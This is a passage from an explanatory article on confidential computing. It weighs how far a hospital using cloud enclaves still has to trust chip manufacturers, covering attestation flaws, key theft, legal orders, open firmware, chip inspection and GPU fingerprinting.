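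AMD released a fix, but it protects the hospital only if the patch-level check rejects machines without the fix. ANSSI cites the flaw as an example of weak cryptography undermining attestation.

Intel's error was in its microcode. Allen and colleagues describe how a processor with the ÆPIC Leak flaw failed to clear part of a private register, a small store inside the processor. With only software, an attacker could use the leftover data to extract secrets from running programs and forge reports. Some vulnerable machines kept passing Intel's checks for months after the flaw became public. Revoking trust in them immediately would have cut off every customer who had not yet installed the fix, so a manufacturer that signs patch-level statements has to choose between security and keeping customers' services running.

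The thefts so far involve keys inside particular chips, such as those researchers extracted with interposers. In March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted a root key for SGX from an Intel chip made for low-cost computers. The key sits in hardware fuses, which no update can change. Stealing a manufacturer's own signing key would be far worse, because the thief could certify any number of false devices. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list stolen attestation keys among the cryptographic risks of such systems. They separately warn that attackers could alter a supplier's source code or swap hardware on its way to the data centre.

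Bellemare quotes earlier research on how a single malicious employee can compromise a component that ends up in many products. Even at an honest company, an employee with access to the design could hide a function in it, and somebody at the factory could alter an untampered design during production.

The evidence on legal orders is harder to judge because the orders may be secret. The Register's *Europe built sovereign clouds to escape US control* (2026) argues that a 2024 US law exposed hardware makers to secret surveillance orders with gag clauses. The law covers service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but it does not name chip makers, so a court might read it more narrowly than the article does. The law was temporary, and when it expired in April 2026, Congress extended it by 45 days while it debated reforms. The article gives no example of an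 order to Intel or AMD, but a gag clause would keep such an order out of the news.

According to The Register, an order could take effect through the management engine, a small computer inside the processor that runs beneath the operating system. AMD's version is the same security processor that helps enforce SEV. In the same article, Aurélien Francillon of the French engineering school EURECOM argues that an attacker would have to get past other defenses before using a back door in the chip, so network isolation and monitoring would stop all but "very high-end attacks". John Goodacre, a professor of computer architectures, counters that the engine can share the main computer's network address, so a firewall can't tell their traffic apart.

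The documented misuse of such an engine did not involve its manufacturer. In 2017, Microsoft reported that a state-backed group called PLATINUM had smuggled data out through Intel's remote-management feature, in some cases by logging in with the default username and no password. Intelligence agencies also have other ways to compromise hardware. The article describes how America's National Security Agency routinely intercepted equipment in transit and preferred to plant its tools in firmware. A customer who worries about governments therefore has to consider interception during shipping as well as court orders.

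### When one company makes the chips and runs the servers

A false report is useful only to someone who can also direct customers to the false machine. When AMD chips are in another company's data centre, this normally requires both companies to take part, or one to take part and a break-in at the other. ANSSI says customers need not trust the cloud company as long as it does not collude with the manufacturer.

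Amazon would not need a partner, because it controls the hardware, the servers and the keys that sign Nitro's reports. NCC Group reviewed Nitro's security claims in 2023, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that such controls can be hard for outsiders to verify. The signed reports are therefore weak evidence that Amazon, as a company, has not tampered with the system.

Apple combined the roles even more closely in the first version of Private Cloud Compute by using its own chips, servers and operating system. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach contrast this with an ordinary cloud, where one company may make the hardware, another assemble it and a third maintain the software. Each handover gives somebody a chance to tamper with the machine or lose track of it. Apple can follow its hardware from the factory to the data centre, but outsiders cannot verify the result. Its public software log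 lets researchers detect false statements by Apple about the code, but the proof that a particular server runs that code still comes from Apple's hardware.

The newer version on Google Cloud also involves Intel, NVIDIA and Google. This divides the power only if an iPhone must verify all the required signatures before connecting. If any one company's approval were enough, each new supplier would add another way to break into the system.

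### Does a second manufacturer help?

Two companies sign the evidence for the hospital's server. The same is true of the machines in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, where the customer receives Intel's report on the virtual machine together with NVIDIA's report on the GPU. To illustrate how the risks combine, suppose that each manufacturer has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and that the failures are independent.

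If an attacker must forge both reports, both manufacturers have to fail:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

The risk to secrecy moves in the opposite direction. The notes are readable inside the processor and again inside the GPU, so a leak from either chip exposes them:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or 1.99%

A second manufacturer would make forged evidence 100 times less likely and a leak almost twice as likely.

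The hospital's evidence does not get the full benefit today. The TEE.fail attack passed NVIDIA's check with a genuine report borrowed from a GPU in another computer, so a failure on the processor's side was enough to make the combined report false. Until each report identifies the other's chip, the chance of this stays close to 1%.

The failures may not be independent either. AMD and NVIDIA are both American companies, and both have their most advanced chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. If half of each company's risk comes from a cause that would affect both, such as a legal order or a compromised factory, the chance that both fail rises to about 0.5%, 50 times the figure for independent failures. The chance that at least one fails drops to about 1.5%.

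Using hardware from several manufacturers helps most when the data is not secret. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025), a paper on decision-making in blockchain projects, warns that a single enclave "concentrates trust in one hardware instance and its manufacturer". An organisation that counts public votes can run the count on Intel, AMD and Amazon hardware and compare the totals. If the hospital processed its notes this way, all three manufacturers would have an opportunity to leak them.

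The hospital cannot encrypt its notes directly for NVIDIA's current GPUs. If it could, only NVIDIA's 1% would apply to the notes.

### Opening the firmware and the design

Publishing firmware source code lets outsiders look for flaws and back doors. Intel has released the source code of its TDX module, and AMD has released source code for SEV firmware. NVIDIA has released the source code of its main driver and its attestation tools, but not of most of the software inside the GPU. Source code is much more useful if outsiders can rebuild the exact file that the manufacturer signed.

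Manufacturers could also put every firmware release in a transparency log, so that NVIDIA could not give one data centre a special version without leaving a public trace. This would limit the power to sign firmware that leaks data, but it would not expose a false device, which could report any hash its maker chose.

A manufacturer can go further by using an open-source root of trust, which makes public the design of the component that checks firmware and signs reports. OpenTitan and Caliptra are the best-known examples, and Ansari cites a proposal to use one of them in chips that enforce limits on AI. Francillon, who studies such hardware, describes OpenTitan as a small, separate chip that can protect keys and sign reports. It cannot run Linux or an AI model, so the hospital's notes would still pass through a closed processor and a closed GPU.

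Open chips are a long way from replacing proprietary ones. Bellemare lists open manufacturing kits for features of 90 to 180 nanometres, whereas NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs use a process marketed as 4 nanometres. European campaigners usually suggest RISC-V, an open processor architecture, as the alternative, but Francillon expects it to take decades to compete in data centres. Arm took nearly 20 years to gain a real presence there, according to The Register.

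### Inspecting the chips themselves

A trustworthy design doesn't protect users if the factory builds a different chip. To check for this, laboratories can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design, but manufacturers keep the design secret. The method also destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample and has to infer that the rest are like it.

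Suppose a group of hospitals buys 1,000 GPUs and destroys 100 chosen at random. If the manufacturer altered ten of them, the chance that the inspectors miss all ten is about

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Sampling can detect a flaw in every chip but works poorly against a targeted one. If the manufacturer altered a single chip for a single customer, sampling would have a 90% chance of missing it. X-ray methods might eventually examine a chip without harming it, though Bellemare describes this research as early-stage.

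Bellemare also suggests a way to stop manufacturers from keeping copies of chip keys. Transistors with the same design never behave exactly alike, and a circuit called a physical unclonable function turns these differences into a key. The manufacturer cannot choose the differences or reproduce them in another chip. Simple versions are already common in small connected devices. After inspecting a chip, a laboratory could add the chip's public key to a public record, and the hospital would accept only keys in that record.

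This protects the key but not the rest of the chip. A manufacturer could build a perfect key circuit next to a back door, unless the key somehow depended on every part of the chip. Everyone would also have to trust the inspectors.

### Second signatures, location and timing

The hospital can already require the cloud company's list of machines to carry a signature that AMD and NVIDIA do not control. A national security agency or a group of large customers could also countersign each firmware release. If they approved whatever the manufacturer sent without understanding it, the second signature would add little beyond a record of the release.

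Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, try to identify a GPU without any manufacturer's key. A GPU contains many small processing units, and each takes a slightly different time to reach each part of memory. A customer's program can measure these times and use the pattern as a fingerprint. On one GPU, these times typically varied by only 0.09 of a clock cycle during six hours of heavy use. On a B200, reads that crossed between the two halves of the chip took 30 cycles longer, which helps show that a rented GPU is the advertised type.

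The method correctly distinguished two GPUs every time, but they were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the harder task of telling apart two GPUs of the same model.

They also checked where the B200 was. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that arrives after 0.79 milliseconds puts a machine within

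½ × 0.00079 s × 200,000 km/s = 79 km

of the computer that asked. They used replies to 169 measuring devices around the world and discarded one as impossible. The others placed the GPU within 44 km of the data centre its provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoy locations.

Alpay and Alpay say that the method does not verify firmware or keep anything secret, and they regard a manufacturer's attestation as stronger where it exists. A dishonest operator can refuse to run the test or add delays. Software on the machine being tested also supplies the timings, and it could report old ones. The hospital might use the fingerprint as an easy extra check that its usual GPU is still there, but not as a reason to send notes.

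### A narrower trust in fewer hands

Supporters of enclaves can fairly answer that the hospital trusts the chip manufacturer anyway, since an ordinary processor could leak notes as easily as a protected one. Without enclaves, the hospital would still have to trust AMD, and it would also have to trust the cloud company's administrators and any reseller in between. Vincent Strubel, who directs ANSSI, similarly argues in The Register that every cloud service, whatever its nationality, depends on components that Europe does not fully control.

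A manufacturer also has more to lose than an administrator with a grudge. A false certificate carries the manufacturer's signature, so if the hospital keeps the reports and certificates it receives, researchers could later prove what happened. The manufacturer would have risked its whole server business to read one hospital's notes. This deterrent is much weaker when a court orders the manufacturer to sign or a thief signs with a stolen key.

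Critics worry about scale, because an error in AMD's signature check affects the customers of every cloud that uses the chips, while a dishonest cloud employee can harm only one company's customers. A customer who loses faith in a cloud company can move to another, but may well find the same processors there. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports a similar argument from Stanford researchers, who say that governments buying AI systems from American companies gain control over where the machines are and which country's law applies, but not over the underlying technology. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, is among those that question whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty, according to SC Media. Sardar cites trust in chip makers outside Europe as one reason for a research group on accountability.

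Confidential computing suits the hospital, whose main worry is an employee or intruder at the cloud company. The hospital no longer has to trust many people who could read its notes at any time. It still has to trust two manufacturers, but they would need to make a special effort to read the notes. A European defence ministry that wants to keep secrets from the American government is in a different position, because that government may be able to compel both manufacturers at once. For such cases, ANSSI recommends dedicated hardware and close attention to the whole supply chain. The ministry would probably still have to buy American chips, so it should keep them in its own building and strictly limit what can leave the network.
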